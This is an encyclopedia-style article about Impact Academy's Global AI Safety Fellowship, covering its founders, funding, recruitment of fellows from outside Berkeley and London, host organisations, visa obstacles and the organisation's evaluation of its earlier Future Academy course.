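# Impact Academy's Global AI Safety Fellowship

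## Impact Academy, its earlier programmes and its funding

The Global AI Safety Fellowship is a paid placement of three to six months at an organisation that works on AI safety. The non-profit Impact Academy runs it and opened it to applicants from any country in late 2024. Ogar (2024) announced it on 27 November in *Impact Academy Global AI Safety Fellowship 2025 (Fully-funded)* on Opportunity Desk, a website that lists grants and jobs. The deadline was 31 December. Applicants had to be free for at least three months of full-time work from February or March 2025, according to Opportunities for Africans, a similar site. In *Launching applications for the Global AI Safety Fellowship*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Impact Academy offered fellows a full-time place in a research group, money for salary, living expenses and research costs, and regular mentoring and coaching.

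### AI safety and its hubs

AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Technical researchers test models for dangerous abilities, look for ways to supervise systems that act on their own, and try to make models behave reliably in situations their training did not cover. When announcing its own safety fellowship, OpenAI (2026) listed priorities including evaluation, robustness, the oversight of AI agents, ethics, privacy and severe misuse.

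Some people limit "AI safety" to preventing catastrophes on the scale of human extinction, while others include problems with biased or intrusive systems already in use. One reader of the copy of the launch post on LessWrong, a forum where much of the field's discussion takes place, complained that Impact Academy had not made clear which meaning it intended. Impact Academy replied that it would take the point into account in its next publicity. Its planning documents are clearer, as they refer to global catastrophic risks, meaning dangers that could do enormous harm worldwide.

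Jobs in this field are unusually concentrated geographically. Future Impact Group's *Our Vision for FIG* describes most openings on the world's most pressing problems as full-time, in-person roles "in just a handful of cities". Future Impact Group has a reason to stress this, because it offers part-time remote research as an alternative, but the locations of AI safety organisations support the claim. Their main hubs are Berkeley and London. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters across the bay from Berkeley in San Francisco, and London has Google DeepMind and the British government's AI Security Institute.

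Shared offices give organisations a further reason to settle near each other, because people who work in them hear about openings and find collaborators there. Constellation runs a research centre in Berkeley, where fellows on its *Astra Fellowship* spend five months. The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a charity, is based at Old Street in London. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* lists coworking and event spaces among the standard tools of field-building, which means bringing people into a field and helping them progress in it.

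Capable researchers in Lagos or Bangalore face obstacles that have little to do with ability, most obviously visas. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative runs a paid spring fellowship of about ten weeks in Harvard Square, but participants must already hold a US work permit. The examples it gives, OPT and CPT, are permissions for foreign students at American universities, so they do not help someone who has studied and worked only at home.

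Connections to the AI safety community also matter in hiring. *New talent is coming to AI safety what happens next* draws on 25 interviews, 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and 7 with leaders and recruitment specialists inside it. One candidate pointed out that in-person work tests lasting several days are hard for anyone outside a few countries because of travel, visas and existing commitments. Five people on the hiring side described screening questions that favour candidates who have attended the community's events, taken part in its programmes and picked up its vocabulary. Most of the candidates came forward after reading an earlier article on the same subject, so the interviews are better evidence that these obstacles exist than of how common they are.

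Money is another obstacle. Most of the candidates in those interviews had spent hundreds of hours on applications, courses and conferences, and at least three had given up secure, well-paid jobs. Moving to Berkeley or London also means paying high rent. The *Safety Fellowship* listing for OpenAI's programme gives the location as remote or Berkeley, so people can avoid that expense by staying where they are. Impact Academy chose instead to move researchers to the hub and cover the expense.

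### From Future Academy to AI

*Brief Theory of Change and Plans*, an Impact Academy document, says that Vilhelm Skoglund, Sebastian Schmidt and Lowe Lundin founded the organisation in February 2023. They had already run a course called Future Academy, and their work did not begin with AI safety. Skoglund and Schmidt had led national groups in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to find out how to do the most good. In *Vilhelm Skoglund*, a profile for Future Academy, Skoglund introduced himself as secretary-general of Effective Altruism Sweden. In *Sebastian Schmidt*, Schmidt said he had done biosecurity research at Stanford, earned a medical degree and co-founded Effective Altruism Denmark. He also worked as a coach. Lundin had studied engineering physics and worked on AI in venture capital and finance.

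Future Academy was a free six-month course for 21 university students and people early in their careers. They met for four weekends of workshops and talks, with monthly online events in between. Each fellow worked on a project with a mentor and received professional coaching. At the end, all of them attended EAGx Nordics, an effective altruism conference, where four presented their work. AI was one of several themes. The projects included a study of public feeling about AI risk, a philosophy paper on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), and a plan for an organisation to improve research talent in Tanzania.

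The founders wanted to find out whether they could attract talented people who knew little about effective altruism and came from places such programmes usually miss. In the July 2023 evaluation, Impact Academy reported that 40% of the fellows came from Southern and Eastern Europe and took this as confirmation that it could. It judged the course a success on its own measures, but said it did not want to run Future Academy again in exactly the same form.

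Impact Academy then planned two programmes. The first was a second Future Academy, this time in India, which kept the broad curriculum but had separate tracks for fellows with different priorities. The second was an online AI policy fellowship, Impact Academy's first programme designed around AI alone. It offered mentoring and a project to people in the early or middle stages of a policy career and to graduates of top universities. Impact Academy had begun to act on this second plan by 29 August 2023, when Lundin advertised for someone to lead the AI governance work. The advertisement appears in the list of forum posts under Schmidt's profile. There is no public record of whether either programme ran as planned.

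Impact Academy's stated purpose narrowed over time to AI. Early on, it aimed to help people "solve our most pressing problems", which could include global poverty as well as AI. The mission statement in its 2023 planning document narrowed this to careers that "mitigate global catastrophic risks". In the launch post of late 2024, the only stated aim was "the safe and beneficial development of AI". Throughout, Impact Academy looked for talent in countries far from the hubs.

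### Axiom Futures and the Indian pilot

In its planning document, Impact Academy also said it intended to incubate new organisations. In 2024 it incubated Axiom Futures, an AI safety research and training initiative based in India, which started an introductory course and a research fellowship that year.

Axiom Futures announced the AI Safety Careers Course in May 2024 and closed applications on 19 May. The online course ran for eight to ten weeks between 10 June and 31 August. Participants worked through one module a week and discussed it in a seminar with a facilitator, and the organisers expected some of them to go on to their own projects. The organisers invited students and young professionals from economics, law and public policy as well as the sciences, and would consider high-school pupils who had already shown an interest. The course was mainly for Indians at home and abroad, but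 other nationalities could apply, and the organisers particularly encouraged people from elsewhere in the Global South.

The Summer Pilot Fellowship, which began in June 2024, was much closer to the programme that followed. Axiom Futures designed it as two months of full-time work on a technical alignment project, open to advanced students and working professionals. Fellows received a stipend, housing and office space in Bangalore, and a funded week in London. One mentor was a doctoral candidate at McGill University and Mila, the AI institute in Montreal, and a research adviser to FAR.AI, a non-profit AI safety laboratory in Berkeley. Another was a research engineer at FAR.AI and Axiom Futures' research manager. Axiom Futures' programme page invited people to meet the team at LISA, so the London trip seems to have been meant both to reward fellows and to introduce them to the hub.

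The Global AI Safety Fellowship is also full-time and paid, and each fellow again works under researchers from an established organisation. FAR.AI, whose staff had mentored in Bangalore, was one of the host organisations when the global programme opened.

The biggest change was the location of the work. In the pilot, fellows lived and worked in Bangalore and visited a hub for one week. The global programme was to place them at the host organisation for three to six months, and recruitment was no longer centred on one country. Working in person with a possible employer for months ought to do more for a newcomer's network than a short visit, and Impact Academy held out the prospect of continued full-time work for fellows who did well. This design also depends more on visas. Except for the week at a hub, Indian fellows in the summer 2024 pilot could take part without one.

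Impact Academy anticipated visa delays and offered to let affected fellows work from its shared offices "at global AI safety hubs" until their visas came through. It did not name the cities. If the offices were in Berkeley and London, the offer would help fellows who could enter one country while waiting for a visa to the other, but would do little for those who needed visas for both.

### Funding

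Public information about Impact Academy's funding mostly concerns 2023. In May of that year, Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker now named Coefficient Giving, recommended a $62,000 grant to Stiftelsen Impact Academy, the Swedish foundation behind the organisation. The grant was for Future Academy, which Open Philanthropy described as a way to introduce promising people to effective altruism and related ideas. It would have covered a little over a quarter of the programme's full cost, which Impact Academy put at $229,726, including salaries for the equivalent of about two full-time core staff. Impact Academy acknowledged other supporters without naming them.

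In the planning document, Impact Academy reported having received "$3+ million" to set up the organisation and carry out its next projects in 2023. That is about thirteen times what Future Academy cost. Impact Academy named no donors and gave no breakdown between the India edition, the policy fellowship and its own running costs, so it is unclear how much remained when the Global AI Safety Fellowship opened more than a year later.

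The fellowship's funder and budget are not public. No known grant names the fellowship, and no annual accounts of Stiftelsen Impact Academy are readily available. The $62,000 was for a different programme, and the $3 million was for the organisation's start and its 2023 projects, so neither can safely be credited to placements that began in 2025 at the earliest. The only specific figure in the launch post is a $2,000 reward for anyone who refers a successful candidate. The post lists the kinds of expense that the financial package covers but not the amounts, and it does not specify whether Impact Academy or the host organisation pays the fellow's salary. If hosts pay the salaries, Impact Academy's costs would mainly be for recruitment, coaching and office space.

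No known record shows that either of the two foundations Skoglund helps lead paid for any of Impact Academy's work, though his roles there make them possible candidates for its unidentified donors. Foresight Institute's *Vilhelm Skoglund* describes him as chief executive of a family office, president of the Astralis Foundation, which works on AI, and chair of the board of the FROS Foundation, where his brief includes "enabling global talent". That phrase is very close to Impact Academy's mission statement, but neither the similar wording nor the shared founder is evidence of a grant.

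### Present name and leadership

Impact Academy has since changed its name to SteadRise, according to Lundin's profile on the Effective Altruism Forum. SteadRise was advertising for staff on a careers page that was online in June 2026. It calls itself an AI safety field builder that finds and supports experienced people for work on catastrophic risk from advanced AI. This is a narrower audience than before, as Future Academy had taken students. The July 2023 evaluation had already raised the possibility of recruiting people with at least three years of work experience, because the wider community seemed to want them.

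SteadRise was recruiting an executive team. Its *Director of Programs* advertisement offered £85,000 to £100,000 for a senior executive with "co-founder-style ownership" of the programmes that move experienced professionals into full-time AI safety work. London was preferred, with visa sponsorship possible, but candidates could work remotely from any country.

At least one founder has a full-time post elsewhere. Lundin heads the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaking fund at the Centre for Effective Altruism. Skoglund's biography on the Astralis staff page lists co-founding Impact Academy among his earlier activities, according to a March 2026 copy in Longterm Wiki's *Astralis Foundation*. Schmidt's forum profile still opens with a description of Impact Academy under its old name, but this does not show whether he works there now. Neither of SteadRise's recruitment notices identifies a chief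 executive or mentions the Global AI Safety Fellowship by name.

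## How fellows are recruited, selected and placed

Impact Academy accepted applications for the 2025 round on a rolling basis and urged people to apply early. Besides offering the $2,000 referral reward, it hired part-time contractors, called talent identification advisors, to find candidates in their own regions and professional circles.

### Paid search

Impact Academy's *Talent Identification Advisor*, an advertisement on a New Zealand effective altruism job board, offered $30 an hour. The suggested workload was 10 to 12 hours a week for up to eight weeks, which would come to between $2,400 and $2,880 for the full period. Advisors would also get $2,000 for each person they found who was not already in Impact Academy's database and who won a placement. Advisors with good networks and experience of this kind of search could negotiate a higher rate.

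The job required only a basic understanding of AI safety. Impact Academy would supply a script and written procedures, and let advisors choose their methods. It suggested going to events for programmers, asking professors to contact former students, and working through their LinkedIn connections. It also suggested online groups for olympiad competitors and Python programmers, and the professional circles around large technology companies and quantitative trading firms, which trade using mathematical models. Another version of the *Talent Identification Advisor* listing, on the careers site Escape the City, named Singapore, India, Hong Kong, South Korea, Hungary, Romania, Morocco and South Africa among the regions of particular interest.

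Paying for referrals makes sense for a programme that wants people from outside the hubs. Researchers in Berkeley or London hear about openings from colleagues, and regular readers of LessWrong or the Effective Altruism Forum could see the launch post. A machine learning engineer at a bank in Bucharest would probably miss both, and might not be looking for a new job. An open call can still attract many applicants. Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, a fundraising page for a three-month programme in Cape Town, reported more than 1,000 candidates before the deadline. But a large pool may not include the few people a programme most wants, and people who already have good jobs are the least likely to apply unprompted. The referral reward also carried little risk for Impact Academy, which owed nothing unless a candidate won a placement.

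The channels Impact Academy suggested to advisors included effective altruism and AI safety groups, as well as alumni of the Atlas Fellowship and Non-trivial, two selective programmes for talented young people. Many people in those networks would have heard of AI safety fellowships anyway. There is no public record of how many advisors Impact Academy hired or how many fellows they found.

### Eligibility and published criteria

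Applicants had to be at least 18 in January 2025. Impact Academy described its ideal candidate under four headings: programming, machine learning, a record of excellence, and an interest in reducing the risks from advanced AI. The examples given for these were mildest in the launch post, whose LessWrong version is titled *Launching Applications for the Global AI Safety Fellowship 2025!* Ogar and Opportunities for Africans published stricter examples, and those in the brief for advisors were stricter still.

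| Criterion | Launch post | Listings by Ogar and Opportunities for Africans | Brief for advisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | More than a year of relevant professional experience | More than a year of software engineering at a leading technology firm | More than a year in a machine learning job at a large technology or quantitative trading firm |
| Machine learning | Semester-long university courses, significant research projects or publications | A first-author research paper | First authorship in a top publication, or a best-paper award at a top conference |
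| Excellence | Outstanding achievements in academic or other areas | 99th percentile in standardised tests, such as olympiads or exams for graduate study | A medal at an international olympiad, a 99.9th-percentile result in a very competitive university entrance exam, or a degree from one of the region's best technical universities |
| Interest in AI risk | Interest in research to reduce it | The same | At least a "mild to moderate interest" in technical AI safety |

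The last column lists signs of talent for advisors to look for, and a candidate did not need all of them. Advisors could also put forward especially promising current students. Still, the standards differ considerably, since a 99.9th-percentile result is ten times as rare as a 99th-percentile one.

Impact Academy's launch post encouraged people to apply even if they did not meet every criterion. Neither Ogar nor Opportunities for Africans repeated this, although a third listing, andpurpose.world's *Call for Grant Applications*, included a version of it. Readers of a website for African applicants therefore saw the harder examples without the reassurance, while LessWrong readers, many of whom already knew the field, saw the easier ones. If this had any effect, it probably discouraged some of the people Impact Academy most wanted to reach.

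The criteria favour people who have already had access to elite training. A first-author paper usually requires a supervisor, computing resources and time to do research. Anyone with a job at a leading technology firm has already been chosen by that firm's recruiters. Olympiads are open to pupils in many countries, but intensive coaching helps, as it does in India's Joint Entrance Examination, which Impact Academy gave advisors as an example of a suitable exam. Several of the priority regions, including Hungary, Romania and South Korea, have long records of success in mathematical olympiads.

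The criteria do not require a degree from a famous Western university or a history in the AI safety community. The advisors' brief refers to the best technical universities in a candidate's own region, and a mild interest in the subject was enough. Candidates would therefore have avoided the screening questions, described by recruiters in *New talent is coming to AI safety what happens next*, that reward people for having attended the right events. The criteria probably most helped people who had come top in their own country's schools and exams but had no connections in Berkeley or London. A self-taught programmer without prizes or a prestigious employer would have had to rely on the allowance for "any other achievements", and Impact Academy has not published how much weight it gave to that.

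### From application to offer

After an initial application, Impact Academy invited candidates to a selection process lasting four to six weeks, according to listings on Ogar and Opportunities for Africans. Both also mention expert-led technical assessments, interview preparation, and a fully funded AI safety training camp with personal mentoring. Their wording is nearly identical, so they almost certainly copied the same text from Impact Academy and do not confirm each other. The launch post does not describe the selection stages or their length, and the official page the listings refer to is not readily available. The listings are therefore good evidence of what Impact Academy advertised in November 2024, but they do not show that every candidate went through those steps.

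The order of the steps is also unclear. The listings present the assessments and interview preparation as benefits for fellows, which suggests that they weren't only meant to eliminate people. Most likely, Impact Academy tested candidates first, then prepared those it liked for interviews with the host organisations, which made the final choice. Its advertisement for advisors supports this, because the reward depended on a candidate being "directly selected for placement" with a partner. The training camp could have come before or after that decision. Either way, someone with an olympiad medal and a mild interest in AI safety would need it to learn the field's main problems before joining a research group.

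Late applicants had little time between selection and the start of the fellowship. Someone who applied on the closing date, 31 December, and began selection immediately would have finished it between 28 January and 11 February. Impact Academy expected fellows to be available from February or March, though each fellow would agree on the exact date with the host. A fellow who already had the right to work in the host's country could have managed this, but one who needed a visa might have had only a few weeks to get it.

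The fellowship is hard to rank against others from its published criteria. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a 2026 forum post, groups programmes by how prepared applicants need to be. It puts the Global AI Safety Fellowship in a middle group for people doing their first mentored research, below the fellowships run by Anthropic and OpenAI, but the examples given to advisors would suit the higher group. The post's author placed the programmes with help from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and called the result "somewhat vibes based", so the placement is weak evidence of the standard Impact Academy applied.

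### The host organisations

Impact Academy's launch post named the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), FAR.AI, Conjecture and the UK AI Safety Institute as "some of" its placement partners. The Escape the City advertisement, written before applications opened, listed Mila in place of the UK AI Safety Institute. andpurpose.world's listing includes all five and gives the placement locations as the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. Impact Academy never claimed that the shorter lists were complete, so an omission does not necessarily mean that a host had withdrawn.

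CHAI is a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, that aims to develop AI systems that are provably beneficial to people. CHAI's *Work With Us* lists topics including the structure of human preferences, how a machine should act on behalf of several people at once, and cooperation between AI systems. In CHAI's *Our People*, one research fellow describes studying how models handle unfamiliar inputs, and another has worked out conditions under which advanced planning systems could be expected to escape human control. CHAI's own research fellowship lasts two years and requires a doctorate, so an Impact Academy fellow would probably have had more in common with its interns. According to *CHAI 2026 Internship Opportunities*, interns carry out a project with a mentor, and most projects lead to a first-author workshop paper.

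FAR.AI, the Berkeley non-profit whose staff mentored fellows in the Indian pilot, looks for weaknesses in AI systems and studies their inner workings. *Research Engineer*, a job description on its website, lists work on breaking through the safeguards of language models and on detecting deception using the game Among Us. According to a separate advertisement with the same title, engineers there write machine learning code, run experiments and are credited as authors when FAR.AI submits the results for publication. A fellow with a software background could have done similar work. That job was open to remote workers anywhere in the world, at $80,000 to $175,000 a year, so a strong engineer in Hungary could have applied directly, without the fellowship.

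Conjecture is an AI company whose main safety project in 2024 was "cognitive emulation", an attempt to build systems that reason in ways people can follow and control. The explanatory article *What is Conjecture's research agenda?* gives the example of a system that is good at chess for the same reasons that people are. A fellow there might have helped build such systems or check whether their reasoning was as understandable as intended. Conjecture also had a policy of withholding research it considered dangerous to release, so a placement might not have led to a publication.

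The UK AI Safety Institute is a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities. On 14 February 2025, just as the first placements could have begun, the government renamed it the AI Security Institute, which DSIT (2025), the British science and technology department, called a "reset". Kyle (2025), the minister responsible, wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government also wanted the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed", according to a ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025). Fellows could have designed or run such tests, though a candidate who applied in December with broader interests might have found the institute's priorities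 narrower when they arrived.

Much of the research at Mila, the Montreal institute, is general machine learning, but Mila has strong links to AI safety. Staff from Mila and the British institute share the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, a survey led by Yoshua Bengio of the evidence on AI risks. On the Axiom Futures programme page, the Mila doctoral candidate who mentored in Bangalore listed AI agents and ways to reduce misinformation among his recent subjects. A fellow at Mila could have joined a similar project.

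### Pay, support and visas

Impact Academy published no amounts for the fellows' financial package, and its listings say only that pay would be competitive and "tailored to your location". "Location" could mean the fellow's home country or the city of the placement. A salary that is competitive in Bangalore would be low for Berkeley, although the separate promise to pay living expenses might have made up the gap. Other programmes publish exact figures. *AI Safety Fellow*, a listing for Anthropic's four-month programme, gives a weekly stipend of $3,850 in the United States, £2,310 in Britain or 4,300 Canadian dollars in Canada.

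Fellows would receive mentoring, coaching and materials for learning the basics of AI safety. Impact Academy's team would do the coaching. The launch post does not specify whether the mentors would be Impact Academy staff or researchers at the host organisation, or how often fellows would meet them.

Fellows would work in person at the host, "subject to visa". In the launch post, Impact Academy did not promise to sponsor visas or pay the fees, and a host might have had to do both. Anthropic's programme requires fellows to already have the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada, which excludes many of the people Impact Academy's advisors were looking for. CHAI will sponsor visas for its own research fellows and contribute to the costs for their partners and children. For its *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) offers to sponsor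 three-month work visas.

GovAI also warns successful applicants that they will have to stay in the country where they apply for the visa for part of the processing time. A similar rule would have made Impact Academy's offer of shared office space during visa delays less useful, because a fellow who had to wait in Morocco for a visa could not use an office in London. Starting remotely from home would have helped such a fellow more, but Impact Academy did not mention that option.

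The prospect of a permanent job was one of the fellowship's main attractions, but Impact Academy described it in two ways in the same post. In the opening summary, it said there "may be opportunities" to continue full-time, depending on the fellow's performance and whether both sides were happy. Later, it said fellows who performed well "would have reliable opportunities" to stay with their host. Only the hosts could provide those reliable opportunities, and none is known to have publicly committed to hiring successful fellows.

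### What the hosts confirmed and the LessWrong exchange

The hosts gave the fellowship little public support. When a LessWrong reader considering applying asked whether it was reputable, Impact Academy replied that people from the host organisations had shared it on Twitter, and linked to three examples. These posts show that some staff knew about the programme and were willing to publicise it, but not how many fellows any host had agreed to take or on what terms. CHAI's recruitment page describes its own fellowship and ways to collaborate without mentioning Impact Academy, but organisations often leave outside schemes off such pages, so the omission means little.

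Another commenter on the same post was more critical, finding it "very salesy" and disliking that it came from an organisation's account. They also rejected the claim that fellows would work with "the world's leading AI safety organisations". They thought that perhaps only FAR.AI, of the five hosts then listed, deserved that description, and that it was a mistake to give any organisation such a title. The same person made the complaint about the unclear meaning of "AI safety", and thought work on near-term problems such as bias and censorship was much less valuable than work on existential risk, and usually harmful.

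Impact Academy denied any dishonesty but admitted that it had meant the opening to be "eye-grabbing/mildly salesy", because the text was promotional material for several platforms. It called posting from an organisational account "a sincere mistake" and agreed that it should have been more careful with the word "leading". One reader wrote that the post had persuaded them to apply later that month if their circumstances allowed.

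Unlike the passage the commenter quoted, the stored version of the post calls the hosts "leading AI safety organisations", without "the world's", and leaves Mila off the list. But in the opening summary, Impact Academy still promises work with "some of the world's leading AI safety labs and research institutions".

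## Cohorts, outcomes and how they could be measured

There is no public record of how many people applied to the fellowship, how many it placed in 2025, who they were or where they worked. There is also no known research paper that credits the fellowship, job that followed from it, or second call for applications. Impact Academy may still have placed fellows. *Meet the people behind FAR.AI* gives little more than names and job titles, and the biographies on CHAI's website rarely mention who funded someone's stay, so either page could list a former fellow without identifying them as one.

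### How Impact Academy evaluated Future Academy

The only detailed evaluation Impact Academy is known to have published is of Future Academy, a part-time course for students. The course is too different from a research placement for the results to carry over, but the evaluation shows how Impact Academy judges whether a programme has worked.

According to Impact Academy's *Future Academy Impact Evaluation and Retrospective*, about 400 people applied to Future Academy, 25 started the course in October 2022 and four dropped out before it ended in April 2023. Staff surveyed the fellows before and after the course. For comparison, they offered a $20 gift card for completing a survey to each of the 30 rejected applicants who had come closest to getting in, excluding anyone turned down for already being too involved in effective altruism. Fourteen completed it.

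The main measure was the counterfactual expected career contribution (CECC), a score for how much the course improved a fellow's expected career compared with what would have happened without it. To calculate it, according to Schmidt's *Description of primary metric*, staff first give each person an expected career contribution (ECC), a forecast of how much good the person's career will do.

| ECC | Meaning |
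|---|---|
| Below 0 | On a career path that staff consider actively harmful |
| 0 | Applied by chance, or has no especially promising plans |
| 1 | Has a lasting interest in similar programmes but no concrete plans |
| 2 | Could contribute at a junior level within months or a year, but might not want to or might not excel |
| 10 | Contributes at a junior level, or has more than a 10% chance of reaching 100 |
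| 20 | Has a junior job and is on track to reach 100 |
| 100 | Contributes as much as someone with ten or more years of relevant work, or has around a 10% chance of reaching 1,000 |
| 1,000 | Is among the best in the world and has pioneered an important field |

Staff give each person a provisional category based on things they can observe, such as jobs, theses, forum posts, donations and stated career plans. They then adjust it after rating the person's reasoning, morality, personal development and ability to excel, and noting any red flags. They base these ratings on conversations, what mentors and others told them, and intuition. Staff score everyone at the start and again at the end.

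Finally, staff estimate how much of the change the programme caused, taking the fellow's own estimate into account. The options are 0 for not at all, 0.1 for somewhat, 0.5 for substantially and 1 for completely. The formula is:

CECC = (ECC after − ECC before) × influence

Schmidt's example is an imaginary fellow, Alice, who rises from 2 to 10 and attributes a tenth of the change to the programme. Her score is (10 − 2) × 0.1 = 0.8. The evaluation gives the same answer but leaves out the brackets, without which the expression equals 9.8.

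### The results

The fellows' combined ECC rose from 28 to 79, and the number who scored 10 rose from one to five. After adjusting for its own influence, Impact Academy calculated a total CECC of 22.8, or 1.1 per fellow. About four fellows accounted for most of that total.

The scale makes this kind of concentration likely. With half the credit going to the course, someone who moved from 1 to 10 would add 4.5 points, while someone who moved from 1 to 2 would add only 0.5. Impact Academy chose a steep scale because it believes that a few people do a large share of the good. That may be true, but the steepness makes the total depend on a handful of judgements. If four fellows made the larger move, they contributed 18 of the 22.8 points, and the total would have been 8.4 if staff had estimated the course's influence on those four at 0.1 instead of 0.5.

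One of the fellows who scored 10 was a 23-year-old from Eastern Europe with a background in business administration. He had read a little about effective altruism and wanted to manage ecosystem restoration projects. During the course he reviewed research on how food supply chains hold up in pandemics, and the review was also his master's thesis. By the end, he planned to work for a start-up dealing with an existential risk. Impact Academy took about half the credit. His score was mostly a prediction, because he had not yet found such a job.

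Future Academy cost $229,726 in total, or about $11,000 per fellow and $10,000 per CECC point. A point represents much less than a career. At that price, moving one person from 2 to 10 entirely through the programme's influence would cost about $80,000. The cost per point is also uncertain because the scores are. With the lower estimate of influence on those four fellows, it would have been about $27,000.

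Most fellows considered their projects one of the most important parts of the course, and 18 of the 21 handed one in. They found mentoring valuable, but less so than the projects, although 85% met their mentor at least four times. Impact Academy concluded that it should give projects and mentoring a larger share of the time. A full-time placement under a researcher gives them a much larger share still.

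### The comparison with rejected applicants

After the course, 92% of fellows reported changing their career plans in ways they expected to do more good. So did 10 of the 14 rejected applicants who replied (71%), which suggests that many of the fellows would have made such a change anyway. With so few replies, the gap is also uncertain. If three more of the 14 had given that answer, their figure would have been 93%. Impact Academy acknowledged that the small difference weakened its case for a counterfactual effect.

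It put more weight on the ECC scores, reporting that the rejected applicants scored about 40% lower than the fellows. But this compares totals for groups of different sizes. The fellows' total of 79 covers 25 people, evidently including the four who dropped out, while Impact Academy scaled up the rejected applicants' results to represent 21 people. The averages per person are about 3.2 and 2.2, a gap of roughly 30%.

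Even that result depends on very few people. Two of the 14 rejected applicants scored 10 because they had taken up local community building while helping an AI safety researcher with operations. If two more had scored 10 instead of 1, the rejected group would have had the higher average.

Staff also scored the two groups differently. They had known the fellows for six months. For the rejected applicants, they searched survey answers for signs of interest in causes such as biosecurity, then checked the LinkedIn profiles of the four who seemed relevant. They assumed the other ten were evenly split between scores of 0 and 1. A rejected applicant who had made progress but described it briefly, or in different words, would have received too low a score.

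The groups probably differed before the course began, since the selectors had admitted the applicants they thought most promising. Impact Academy did not score the rejected applicants at the start, so nobody can tell how much of the final gap already existed. The 16 who did not answer the survey may also have differed from the 14 who did. The scorers had themselves designed and run the course. Impact Academy admitted that "we're obviously biased" and said it would have liked a more rigorous comparison, perhaps by outsiders.

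The evaluation also came very early. Impact Academy expected most effects to appear only after a year or two, citing a finding by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that its most important career changes took a median of two years to show up. It planned another survey for December 2023, but only of the fellows, so the comparison could not have continued. If the same median applied to people who started placements in February or March 2025, many of the effects might not appear until early 2027 or later, though it would be clear much sooner whether their hosts had offered them jobs.

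Impact Academy suggested that it might run a randomised controlled trial in 2024 or 2025, but no such trial is publicly known. A trial would have been difficult to run in the Global AI Safety Fellowship because hosts choose their own fellows. A host with two equally good finalists for one place could have picked one at random, but it would take many such pairs to distinguish the effect of a placement from chance.

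### Complaints about an organiser

Three Future Academy fellows felt that one of the organisers had been too pushy about effective altruism. The full evaluation adds that the organiser came across as unprofessional and judgemental. The three felt uncomfortable and became less inclined to engage with the movement. According to Impact Academy, none was suffering lasting harm, and they had come forward to help the programme improve.

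Impact Academy consulted roughly ten people and considered whether the organiser should leave. It decided to keep them, citing a convincing plan for improvement, but said it would change their position immediately if the behaviour recurred. It also recommended appointing someone to look after participants' welfare and making anonymous feedback easier.

Only one of the 21 fellows reported negative effects in the survey, citing stress, expectations and the time and energy the course took, so the standard question did not capture the most serious complaint. A fellow on a placement might have more reason to stay silent, since a mentor at the host could also influence whether they got a permanent job. An evaluation of placements would need to let fellows complain without going through the host.

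### Several programmes, one career

Commenting on the forum summary of the evaluation, a reader raised a problem that affects the whole field. A careers organisation that persuades someone to work on AI safety divides its costs by the number of people it has persuaded. A training programme counts the same person when it divides its own costs, and the research group that hires them counts the resulting paper against the salary it paid. All three figures look better than they should because each leaves out what the others spent.

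Replying for Impact Academy, Schmidt said the CECC was designed to account for this. He gave the example of Alice, whose programme claims credit for only a tenth of her improvement, and added that other organisations, including 80,000 Hours, also seemed careful about how much credit they claimed.

This answers part of the objection, because the influence factor stops Impact Academy from claiming an entire career when a fellow thinks the course played only a small part. But programmes set these factors separately, so their shares of the credit for one career need not add up to one.

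Suppose a programmer moves from 2 to 10 after a $10,000 course and a $40,000 placement, but would have stayed at 2 if either had been missing. The organisers of each could truthfully claim all 8 points, so together they would report 16. The course would appear to cost $1,250 a point and the placement $5,000, although the true combined cost was $6,250 a point. Schmidt's reply does not address this, or the costs to other organisations.

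The problem would be worse for the Global AI Safety Fellowship than for Future Academy, because every placement involves at least two organisations. If the host pays the salary as well as giving up its researchers' time, a cost per fellow based on Impact Academy's budget alone would be far too low. Impact Academy's own recommendation that several organisations jointly hire an outside evaluator could help, because the evaluator could add up all the costs and count each career once.

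### What similar programmes publish

A study of more than 600 alumni of nine AI safety fellowships found that about 80% were still working in the field. This is a useful benchmark for a placement scheme, which aims to bring people into AI safety and keep them there. But selective fellowships admit people who already want to do this work, and without a comparison group it is impossible to know how many would have stayed in the field anyway. The percentage would also be unstable for a small scheme, since one person leaving a cohort of ten would lower it by ten points.

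More than 10% of the alumni took another fellowship. Some may have done so to reach a better research group, and others because they couldn't find a permanent job. Either way, at least two programmes could count each of these people as a success. Impact Academy advertised the chance to stay on with a host, so it would need to report further fellowships separately from jobs.

A programme can establish that it took place by publishing a few basic facts, as the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship in Cape Town shows. AI Safety South Africa runs the fellowship, which covers how AI systems and people can work together safely. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* reports that ten fellows took part, finishing in April 2026, with mentors from Google DeepMind, the University of Toronto and MIT. The University of Cape Town's *Shape the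 future of AI safety and human cooperation* (2025) had advertised a cohort of 12. Although the difference is small, it shows that a cohort report is needed to confirm how many fellows took part.

About one in 100 applicants got in. This is a sign of strong demand and of the organisers' freedom to be selective, but an easy form and wide publicity can also lower the acceptance rate. The rate does not measure the quality of the research. For a scheme that pays people to find candidates, a more informative measure would be how many of those selected came through the paid search and had not heard of the programme before.

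The planned cost in Cape Town was about $20,500 a fellow, according to Manifund. The organisers offered flights, accommodation and a stipend of $3,000 a month, so the stipend would have taken up $9,000 of that over three months. The total is nearly twice Future Academy's cost per fellow, but it pays for three months of full-time research instead of weekends and online events. The figure was a fundraising estimate, so actual spending may have differed.

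The same budget would cover much less in Berkeley. At the $3,850 a week that Anthropic pays its fellows in the United States, one fellow's stipend alone would be about $50,000 for three months. The Cape Town figure is therefore a poor guide to what Impact Academy's placements cost, though it suggests that supporting researchers outside the hubs can be much cheaper than moving them there.

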